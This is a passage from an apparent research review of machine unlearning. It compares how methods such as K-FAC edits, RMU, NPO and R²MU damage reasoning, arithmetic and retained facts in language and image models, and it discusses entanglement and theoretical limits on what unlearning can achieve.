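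The edit damaged some abilities much more than others. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book facts and 66–74% on mathematics, but only 3–16% on memorised text. The table shows results for some of the tests, including those for BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to switch off.

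| Test | Before | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA with a source page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
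| Memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Memorised historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |

The two TriviaQA rows are the clearest evidence that recall and reading rely on partly different weights. The edited model kept 83% of its original score when answering from memory and 95% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. It could still understand a question and find the answer in a text, even when it had lost the stored answer.

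The edited model's performance fell further on mathematics than on factual recall, and it can fail at arithmetic even when its plan for solving the problem is correct. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

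Results on BIG-Bench Hard, the set of written reasoning problems that RWKU also uses, support the same conclusion. Three of its 27 tasks account for about three-quarters of the edited model's net loss, and all three involve counting or calculation. The score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, on counting objects from 62.4% to 39.6%, and on following directions from 70.8% to 62.4%.

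Some of the results that suggest logical reasoning is robust are less informative than others. OLMo-2 scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% on tracking three, five and seven shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 33%, 20% and 14%, so editing could hardly lower its scores. The gain on Boolean expressions also calls for caution. In the example that Merullo and colleagues print as an improvement, the edited model reaches the right answer but wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true along the way. Better evidence comes from tasks on which the original model did well, such as working out who is lying in a chain of statements, where editing changed the score from 82.4% to 82.8%.

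Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of relation between a subject and an object, ordered roughly by how often the two occur together in training text. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the original. Average curvature may explain this because a direction that few texts use has low average curvature, whether those texts contain a memorised passage or an obscure fact.

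The experiment has two main limits for anyone who wants to erase a particular fact. It covers only one family of language models, OLMo-2, although a similar edit also removed memorised labels from image classifiers. The edit also deletes thousands of directions without regard to what they store. BalancedSubnet, which had a list of passages to suppress, removed nearly as much of the memorised training text but kept 90% of the GSM8K score and 98% of the TriviaQA score, so erasing chosen text need not cause a large loss of arithmetic. However, its effect was narrower. It left 60% of the memorised quotations intact, and the edited model often wrote one word over and over after memorised prompts.

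### Weights shared by storing and recalling a fact

A language model may reproduce a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in" correctly but fail to answer "Where was Barack Obama born?" Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, studied which weights connect these two abilities. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on biographical statements about 10,000 invented people and on questions about 5,000 of them, then tested whether it could answer questions about the other 5,000.

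A model trained first on all the statements and then on the questions answered 35.9% of the new questions correctly, while a model trained on a mix of both from the start answered 74.7%. Both models had learned the statements, so the difference was in how well they could retrieve the facts.

To find the weights responsible, Zhang and colleagues developed the cross-task gradient trace. For each weight $i$ and each type of example, it adds up the updates during training:

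$$\Delta_i^{\text{task}}=\sum_{n}\eta_n\,g_{i,n}^{\text{task}}$$

Here $g_{i,n}$ is the gradient on example $n$ and $\eta_n$ is the learning rate at that step. The trace lists the 100 million weights that the statements influenced most and the 100 million that the questions influenced most. Weights on both lists count as shared. The researchers recorded gradients for only 20 of the invented people to save computation.

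Zhang and colleagues reset only the shared weights, less than 2% of the model, to their values before fine-tuning. Accuracy on new questions fell from 74.7% to 8.7% in the model with mixed training, but only from 35.9% to 29.2% in the model with two-stage training. Resetting the same number of random weights did far less harm. Mixed training produced only 1.2 times as many shared weights as two-stage training, so the difference lies mainly in how much the model relied on them. Among the shared weights in attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, more than 60% were in the top tenth of heads.

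A small set of weights gave access to facts about thousands of people, so an unlearning update that suppresses one answer by disturbing those weights would make many other answers unreachable too. This could help explain the damage to facts about unrelated authors in the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, but nobody has yet traced the shared weights during unlearning to check. The existing trace also compares two factual tasks, so it doesn't measure how much either shares with reasoning.

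### The training documents behind facts and procedures

An older approach looks for shared sources in the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked which documents had most influenced a model's answers. They gave 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple linear equations.

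Removing each document and retraining would give exact answers but is impossibly expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect instead. For a document $x$ with loss $L(x)$ and a quantity $f$ measured on the model's answer, the influence is

$$I_f(x)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

Without the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$, this would be the plain inner product of two gradients. The inverse Hessian accounts for weights moving further in flat directions than in sharply curved ones. Ruis and colleagues estimated the Hessian with a refinement of K-FAC and scored 5 million documents. In a check on a fine-tuned 7B model, retraining without the highest-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than retraining without documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity.

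The models mostly relied on different documents for different factual questions. The 500 most influential documents for a question included the answer for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger. They almost never included the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, and many of the top documents contained a formula or code for the calculation. Each document also influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

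If many documents teach one procedure, many inputs should use the resulting weight directions, which should therefore have high average curvature. The robustness of logical reasoning in OLMo-2 fits this prediction. The fragility of arithmetic seems to contradict it, but the two studies measured different things. Ruis and colleagues calculated influence on a complete worked answer, in which most tokens set out the steps and only a few give the results of sums. In the sheep problem, the procedure survived but one sum failed. The same answer could well depend on both a general procedure and narrow weights for calculation.

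In their influence study, Ruis and colleagues considered only the feed-forward weights, which knowledge editors usually treat as the place where facts are stored, and found that procedural documents have influence there too. The study therefore doesn't show that facts and procedures occupy separate weights. It also doesn't show a general reasoning ability, because the correlations held within one type of problem.

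### Reasoning models after unlearning

Reasoning models give a more direct test. They write out a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer, so unlearning can damage the trace as well as the answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) erased the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then tested both models on competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

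NPO reduced the 14B model's scores to zero on all three. RMU did less harm, but the model's traces still revealed relevant information on 31% of the hazardous questions. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed R²MU, which also applies RMU's random target to traces about hazardous topics and adds a term that keeps the activations for mathematical traces close to their original values. The table includes a version without this term.

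| Model and method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without protection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
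| 14B, R²MU without protection | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

MMLU scores again showed little of the damage to reasoning. The unprotected 8B model scored zero on every reasoning test, yet its MMLU score was within a point of the protected model's. In the 14B model, RMU lowered the MMLU score by 5 points and the MATH-500 score by 21.

GPQA has four options per question, so a model that had lost only its scientific knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing. A score of zero means that the model wasn't producing usable answers. Traces on any topic share many phrases, such as "wait" and "I need to figure out", so scrambling the activations for hazardous traces probably scrambled those for other traces too. Protecting only mathematical traces restored the science scores, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge it needed but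 had lost the ability to write a trace.

R²MU works less well on questions about the erased material. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, applied it to R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, using the same 8B model after fine-tuning on the fictitious authors. When asked about authors it should have forgotten, the model revealed nothing, but mainly because between 95% and 100% of its responses were incoherent. It typically repeated a few tokens endlessly and never finished its trace.

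This doesn't contradict the good mathematics scores, since Wang and colleagues measured reasoning on questions unrelated to the forget set. But the damage in R-TOFU also reached retained material. Utility, a combined score for answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts, fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. Because utility measures the quality of answers and not the soundness of reasoning, we can't tell from it how much reasoning ability the model lost. R²MU's protective data was mathematical and may not have covered reasoning traces about people's lives.

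Other methods broke the traces in different ways. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, examined the same 8B model after it had unlearned 1% of the R-TOFU authors:

- Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the true answer, but the lost probability went to other plausible answers and hardly any went to a refusal. The model therefore invented facts.
- Training on refusals changed the final answer without teaching the trace to lead up to it. The model could discuss the protected fact and then abruptly decline to answer.
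- R²MU shifted the model's predictions late in the trace, at the marker that ends it and at the start of the answer, which explains why many traces never ended.

Yan and colleagues trace all three failures to the loss functions, which penalise the old response without specifying a new one. Their method trains the model on a coherent replacement trace that ends in a refusal. Maccoby and Wang leave the weights unchanged. Their system monitors the trace for leaks, cuts it off at the first one and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. Utility stayed at 0.771 or above with no incoherent responses to the original questions, but the facts remain in the weights.

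### Models that reason about images

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on models that take images and text. They tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B unlearn 5% or more of a set of personal profiles, each with a picture. They measured reasoning as the share of reasoning traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash classified as valid and supported by the evidence, using the majority result of three judgments per trace.

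In the comparison on Qwen, every method that changed the weights lowered this share on every part of the benchmark, including questions about people whom the model should remember. R²MU did severe damage, and the model often repeated words such as "wait" without making progress. Some of the decline may reflect lost recall rather than weaker reasoning, because a trace fails if it contains an unsupported statement. A model that has lost some facts about a retained person and guesses at them will fail even if its logic is sound.

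Li and colleagues propose steering the activations while the model runs instead of changing the weights. They estimate which activation directions distinguish step-by-step solutions from direct answers, and remove those directions from the steering vector. A gate switches the steering off for questions that seem unrelated to the forget set. Without the gate and the removal step, classification accuracy on retained people fell from 54.1% to 34.0%. The experiment dropped both safeguards together, so it doesn't show which one matters more. The fall in accuracy does show that unlearning can reduce performance on retained material even when the weights don't change, as the results for representation engineering on RWKU had already suggested.

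### Reports that unlearning improves reasoning

If facts and reasoning compete for the same weights, erasing facts might free capacity and improve a model's reasoning. Two papers report gains that seem to support this, but neither demonstrates it.

*Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan et al., 2025) introduces Selective Disentanglement Unlearning, a method for removing social bias rather than facts. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on biased answers to find the weights with the largest gradients, then adjusts those weights in the original model so that its activations resemble those for fair answers. The paper reports a 62.6% improvement in reasoning over gradient ascent, which had badly damaged the model. Compared with the unmodified model, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 52.6% to 50.9% for Mistral-7B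 and from 62.2% to 59.8% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

After gradient-ascent unlearning, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell roughly to guessing level on all four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, where it dropped from 58.3% to 23.0%. The model kept about 80% of its original score on GSM8K and TriviaQA, the two benchmarks that require a written answer. The bias questions used for unlearning were also multiple-choice, so gradient ascent may have damaged the model's ability to pick an option more than its reasoning or recall. If so, averaging scores over such tests would make the loss of a response format look like a loss of reasoning.

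*Digital Metabolism* (Peng, Fang and Sun, 2026) makes the bolder proposal that removing facts leaves a purer core of logic. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and 15 pairs of cities and countries. During training, a linear classifier tried to identify the city from the activations in layer 20, while the model learned to prevent this. The model also learned to give the right country when the prompt contained it and to avoid it otherwise. Afterwards, it could answer none of the 15 questions from memory but all of them from context. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 cities.

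The evidence for better reasoning is a few GSM8K problems on which the edited model divided its work into numbered steps. Peng and colleagues give no accuracy score for GSM8K, and the original model solved both problems they print. They acknowledge that the numbered steps may be a side effect of the term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. Their theoretical argument assumes that the gradients for facts and for logic are nearly orthogonal. They measured a cosine of 0.11 between the gradients for recalling facts and for answering from context, but didn't measure it for mathematics. Even a cosine of zero would give no reason to expect reasoning to improve.

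### Which kinds of reasoning depend on stored facts

Reasoning from premises in the prompt depends least on stored facts. The K-FAC edit reduced closed-book accuracy by up to a quarter but barely changed most logical and open-book scores. This result comes from one 7B model, but it is stronger evidence than a correlation between gradients or documents because the edit changed the weights directly.

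Reasoning from remembered premises depends on facts, but only on the relevant ones. Erasing the hazardous knowledge in WMDP with R²MU didn't lower the 8B model's score on GPQA, whose questions require a lot of other scientific knowledge. If a question requires an erased fact, the model is meant to fail, unless it can infer that fact from others it retains.

Writing a long trace is a separate ability. Unlearning can destroy it, as seen in the zero scores, by damaging activations that traces on all topics share. A loss term that protects ordinary traces can largely prevent this damage for unrelated questions.

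Arithmetic is the hardest case to classify. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the K-FAC edit caused the largest relative losses in subjects that involve calculation. OLMo-2 kept 68% of its score in mathematics, 74% in chemistry and 78% in business, but 95% in history and all of it in computer science. Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, in which case arithmetic is partly factual recall. Or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use, which would also have low average curvature. Comparing sums that are common in the training data with rare ones of equal difficulty could help decide between these explanations. If the model stores sums as facts, the edit should harm the rare ones most, as it did with company executives.

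## How overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge affects the damage

Many researchers believe that entanglement causes collateral damage, meaning that the more structure two bodies of knowledge share in a model, the more removing one harms the other. The gradient formula for a single layer predicts this, since two examples interfere in proportion to the overlap of their inputs. The prediction is harder to test on a whole network, because knowledge that overlaps with the forget set usually differs from other knowledge in ways besides the overlap.

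### Choosing forget sets with more or less overlap

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They measured overlap between embeddings, the vectors $\phi$ that the network produces just before its final classification layer. Let $\mu_f$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu$ be the average embeddings of the forget set, the retain set and all the training data. The entanglement score is

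$$ES=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\|\phi_i-\mu_r\|^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\|\phi_j-\mu_f\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own average, and the denominator measures how far apart the averages are. A high score means the two sets are thoroughly mixed.

To get forget sets with different scores, Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by distance from $\mu$ and took blocks of 3,000 from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the three blocks scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Even the lowest score indicates heavy overlap. If the two sets are equally spread out, a score of 310 means the average of a small forget set is only about a ninth of the typical spread away from the overall average.

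They compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. Writing $d_f$, $d_r$ and $d_t$ for the differences in accuracy on the forget, retain and test images, their "tug-of-war" score is

$$ToW=(1-d_f)(1-d_r)(1-d_t)$$

Zhao and colleagues scored each unlearning method by how closely its model's accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the forget set, measured on the forgotten, retained and test images. A perfect match scores 1, and a gap of 10 percentage points on all three sets scores 0.73. Every method scored worse on the highly entangled forget set, whose embeddings overlapped heavily with those of retained images, than on the least entangled one. Methods that train the model to give forgotten images wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the wrong label spreads to retained images with similar embeddings.

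This experiment changes the forget set but keeps the model fixed, so it can't establish that entanglement is the cause. Images in different parts of the embedding space may also differ in how strongly the model has memorised them. Zhao and colleagues found that memorisation also makes unlearning harder for most methods. They defined memorisation as the drop in the probability of a correct answer when an image is left out of training. To separate the effect of entanglement from the effects of such properties of the data, an experiment has to keep the data and the unlearning method fixed and vary the model.

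### Varying the model and keeping the data fixed

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, which the unlearning methods never used, and all other articles formed the retain set.

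The models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, a method that steers what a model learns from chosen texts into a small group of weights. One model had ordinary training throughout. The others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps, or for all of them. Wybitul and colleagues left the biology weights in place after training and applied unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained.

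To check that masking had separated the subjects, they averaged each text's final-layer activations over its tokens and scaled the result to length 1. They then compared the resulting clouds of points with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between clouds, as in Zhao and colleagues' work.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where differences in the shape of the clouds also shift their averages, and measures the distance between those averages.
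- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random directions and measures how far the points would have to move along each to turn one cloud into the other.

All three showed biology moving away from the retained subjects as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models split into three entangled and three separated ones. The retained and adjacent subjects also drifted apart, though only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this is because the adjacent articles contain unlabeled biology.

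They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Two were RMU and weighted gradient ascent with a retain loss. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains on retained text while rewarding distance from the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta)=L_r(\theta)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. This loss is computed without any biology text. The model forgets biology because, as the weights change, the retain loss preserves only what the model needs to predict the retained articles.

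Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third. They measured every rise from the model's own starting loss because the six models weren't equally good at the start. The table gives the ordinarily trained model's extra loss as a multiple of the loss in the most separated models.

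| Unlearning method | Retained subjects | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times, error bars overlap | same order, error bars overlap |

The pattern was clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the model with ordinary training did worst at every level of forgetting. With RMU, the one exception was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well as the separated group. RMU also did only about a hundredth as much damage to retained text as weight divergence did, so its fourfold difference is between two very small losses. Adjacent subjects were generally damaged more than retained ones. They are closer to biology, and no retain loss protected them.

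Because the data and methods were the same for every model, differences between forget sets can't explain these results. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other things besides entanglement. For example, masking concentrates biology in one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer, so an unlearning update may need to change fewer weights. All three measures use only the final layer, so they can't distinguish this effect from the separation of representations. There was also only one model at each level of masking, so the error bars show variation between unlearning runs but not between training runs.

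This is still the most direct evidence that the way a model stores knowledge affects collateral damage. The size of the effect depends on the unlearning method, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a model with billions of parameters.

### Damage close to the forget set

An average over all retained data doesn't reveal which parts of it suffer. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked this out exactly for linear regression, where a model with weights $\theta$ predicts $x\cdot\theta$ for an input $x$. They remove one example, $x_f$, by taking $T$ steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. Each step multiplies the model's error on $x_f$ by $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. It also changes the error on a retained example $x_q$ by $2\eta\,(x_q\cdot x_f)$ times the current error on $x_f$. Adding up the steps gives the expected excess in squared error on $x_q$, compared with retraining:

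$$\text{excess}\approx(x_q\cdot x_f)^2\;\frac{\left((1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1\right)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}\;\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random noise in the training labels. The terms left out shrink as the training set grows.

The damage rises with the square of the overlap, so the retained inputs that overlap most with the forgotten ones are damaged most. For inputs of length 1, 20 steps at $\eta=0.05$ produce an excess of about $8.2\,\sigma^2$ at an overlap of 0.5 and $0.33\,\sigma^2$ at an overlap of 0.1. Running 40 steps instead of 20 makes both about 60 times larger.

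Dolgova and Stich also studied training on random labels in a logistic model with at least as many weights as training examples. This training disturbs the prediction on another input through that input's component in the span of the forgotten inputs. Training on the whole retain set at the same time eventually restores the retrained model's predictions on every retained example, but not on new inputs with a component in that span. A model could therefore pass every test on its retain set and still fail on similar questions outside it.

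In the main experiment, half of the couch pictures were deleted from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ if the deleted images had never been in the training set, and adjusts the weights directly to match.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Forgotten couches | New couches |
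|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy about as much on the couches the model should have kept as on those it should have forgotten, although it looks almost harmless in the first column. Accuracy on the couches it should have forgotten also stayed well above the 47.4% that a retrained model achieves by generalising from the other couches.

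The last row shows Dolgova and Stich's own method, which trains a small network on the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones, then uses its predictions on the forgotten images as training targets. Its success supports their view that part of the damage comes from bad targets, because a random label is wrong for both the forgotten image and its neighbours. When the small network was trained on randomly chosen images instead, accuracy on the forgotten couches fell to 20.0%, far below the retrained model's.

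Evidence from language models is mixed on whether damage stays close to the forget set. On RWKU, unlearning harmed knowledge of neighbouring facts much more than it lowered MMLU scores. In the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, it harmed knowledge of unrelated authors almost as much as knowledge of other facts about the target authors. The two results are compatible if damage depends on how close facts are in the model's representations. TOFU's questions about different authors are similar in form, so a model may represent them similarly even when the authors are unrelated.

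### Facts that appear in both sets

Overlap is most severe when the same fact occurs in both the forget set and the retain set. For example, a publisher may demand the removal of a news article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. A model retrained without the article would still be able to answer questions about the earthquake.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK, a benchmark for unlearning data that overlaps with data the model should retain. It has profiles of 120 fictitious professors, spread over five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more that appear nowhere else. A model asked to unlearn one document should forget the 12 professors unique to it and keep the 60 shared ones, which the other four documents still describe.

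Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B. Most stopped the model from reproducing the document's wording, but the underlying facts were harder to separate. The table gives results for six of the methods, with answers scored by their overlap with the correct wording. The last column averages six general tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. Task vector subtraction fine-tunes a copy of the model on the document and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.

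| Method | Only in forgotten document | In all documents | Only in retained documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain loss | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
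| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector subtraction | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Across the nine methods, scores on shared facts fell by 25% to 66% relative to the retrained model. Scores on facts found only in retained documents fell by 18% to 40%, and general scores fell by 1% to 12%. The drop was larger for shared facts than for retained-only facts under eight of the methods, and about the same under RMU. Shared facts had appeared in five training documents instead of one, which might have been expected to make them more resistant to removal.

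The size of these losses partly reflects the design, because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the score on retained-only facts dropped below 70. That rule doesn't explain why shared facts did worse, but the forget loss might, because it lowers the probability of everything in the document, including the 60 profiles that should stay. Adding a retain loss didn't solve the problem. With NPO, it increased forgetting but also lowered the scores on both kinds of retained fact.

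The forget and retain sets can also overlap statistically without sharing any facts. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues consider a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without it should do as well on the forgotten examples as on new test examples, because both come from the same distribution. An unlearning method that pushes performance on the forgotten examples below that level will harm performance on new data as well.

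### Highly connected facts

A related question is whether well-connected facts are harder to remove than isolated ones. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about Harry Potter and about United States senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they built a graph that links people, places and things mentioned together in the source texts. They then scored each prompt $x$ by the entities $n$ that it names:

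$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times $n$ is mentioned in the prompt, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links to the nearest central entity. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter and a minor character two links away, once each, scores $1+0.72=1.72$.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters recalled highly connected facts best, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connectedness score and recall. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on retained data, the correlation was negative for every model and both subjects, between −0.14 and −0.25. A second method, which trains the model to give generic answers, left the correlation positive, at 0.16 to 0.33.

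Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to gradient ascent repeatedly disturbing the weights that a well-connected fact shares with many other forgotten facts. If they are right, a retained fact that shares weights with many forgotten facts should also be at risk. But they measured connections only among forgotten facts, and they calculated the score from the wording of the prompt, not from the model's weights or activations.

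The evidence for a causal effect is weak. Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to change their scores while keeping the question the same. They report that raising the score lowered recall after gradient ascent from 0.13 to 0.04, and that lowering it raised recall from 0.37 to 0.62. But these starting values mean that the high-scoring prompts had better recall before the rewriting, whereas a negative correlation would predict worse recall. Their table also labels the first change as a decrease in score, not an increase. In another comparison, they reworded questions as requests from someone in authority, the style with the highest average score, and recall after gradient ascent increased in all eight combinations of model and subject. Even the strongest negative correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

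### A lower bound for image generators

The experiments so far leave open whether a better method could avoid the damage. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can when concepts overlap. They consider removing a concept such as "horse" from a diffusion model, which generates images from text prompts by removing noise step by step.

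They represent each prompt by the average activation at one layer and one denoising step. A concept's region is the set of activations from prompts whose images show the concept, enlarged by a small radius. The bound is

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

with four quantities:

- $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target region's volume that also belongs to the regions of other concepts.
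- $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the probability that the edited model shows the target concept, for any prompt at all.
- $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average.
- $L$ limits how fast images can change: if an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the image shows a given concept changes by at most $Ld$.

The proof takes the probability that a prompt in the target region produces the concept to be 1 before the edit. After the edit, this probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so the prompt's activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The activations of prompts about other concepts that fall in the overlapping part of the region move by at least as much. If these prompts make up at least a fraction $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts, the average movement over all prompts about other concepts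 is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the researchers estimated $L$ at about 0.174. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, activations in the target region must move by at least 5.5. The bound on $\gamma$ is about 4.4 for horses, where the estimated $\kappa$ is 0.81, and about 1.5 for castles, where it is 0.27. Whenever $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect removal and perfect preservation can't both happen.

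The last step of the proof relies on a strong assumption about how prompts are distributed. It treats $\kappa$, which is a share of the target's region, as a share of the prompts about everything else. In the tests, the horse had seven neighbours in a vocabulary of 65 concepts. If the other 64 concepts are equally common in prompts and only those seven neighbours reach the overlap, at most 11% of the prompts about other concepts can fall there, but the proof requires 81%. The argument is more plausible for an average over close neighbours alone.

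The second step also has a gap, because it assumes that an edit moves prompts with similar activations by similar amounts. An edit to earlier layers could move "horse" and "donkey" by different amounts even if their activations at the chosen layer started out nearly the same. The proof also needs $L$ to hold between the original model and the edited one, but the researchers estimated it by changing prompts in the original model. An edit to later layers might change the image while hardly moving the activations at the chosen layer. $L$ would then have to be very large, and the bound would be close to zero.

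The experiments fit the predicted trade-off. Wang and colleagues compared 13 methods on five concepts. They measured removal as the share of images that no longer showed the target when a prompt named it, and preservation as accuracy on neighbouring concepts relative to the original model. No method averaged both above 90% on removal and above 80% on preservation. STEREO, an aggressive method, scored 99.8% on removal and 18.0% on preservation. Its preservation score fell steadily as the estimated overlap rose, from 32% for neighbours of "castle" to under 2% for neighbours of "dog". On five further concepts, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the estimate rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate is also sensitive to the denoising step; for castles it was 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10.

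The bound can't be applied to language models without a definition of the region for a fact, a value of $L$ that holds across an edit, and evidence that edits can't distinguish overlapping prompts. Wang and colleagues tested only image generators. The bound still gives reason to expect that facts with similar activations will be hard to separate, but the Wikipedia experiment supports this more directly.

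### Unlearning from the forget set alone

A second theoretical limit concerns the information available to the unlearning algorithm. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) ask whether an algorithm given only the trained model and the forget set, with no retained data or records from training, can always produce a model close to the one that retraining would give.

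An unlearning algorithm that is given only the trained model and the deletion request can't always match the result of retraining, because two datasets may produce the same model and yet require different results after the same deletion. For example, a learner might store only the smallest positive example in its training data. One dataset has positive examples at 3, 4 and 95, and another has them at 3, 90 and 95, so both produce the model "3". If someone deletes the example at 3, retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 90 for the second.

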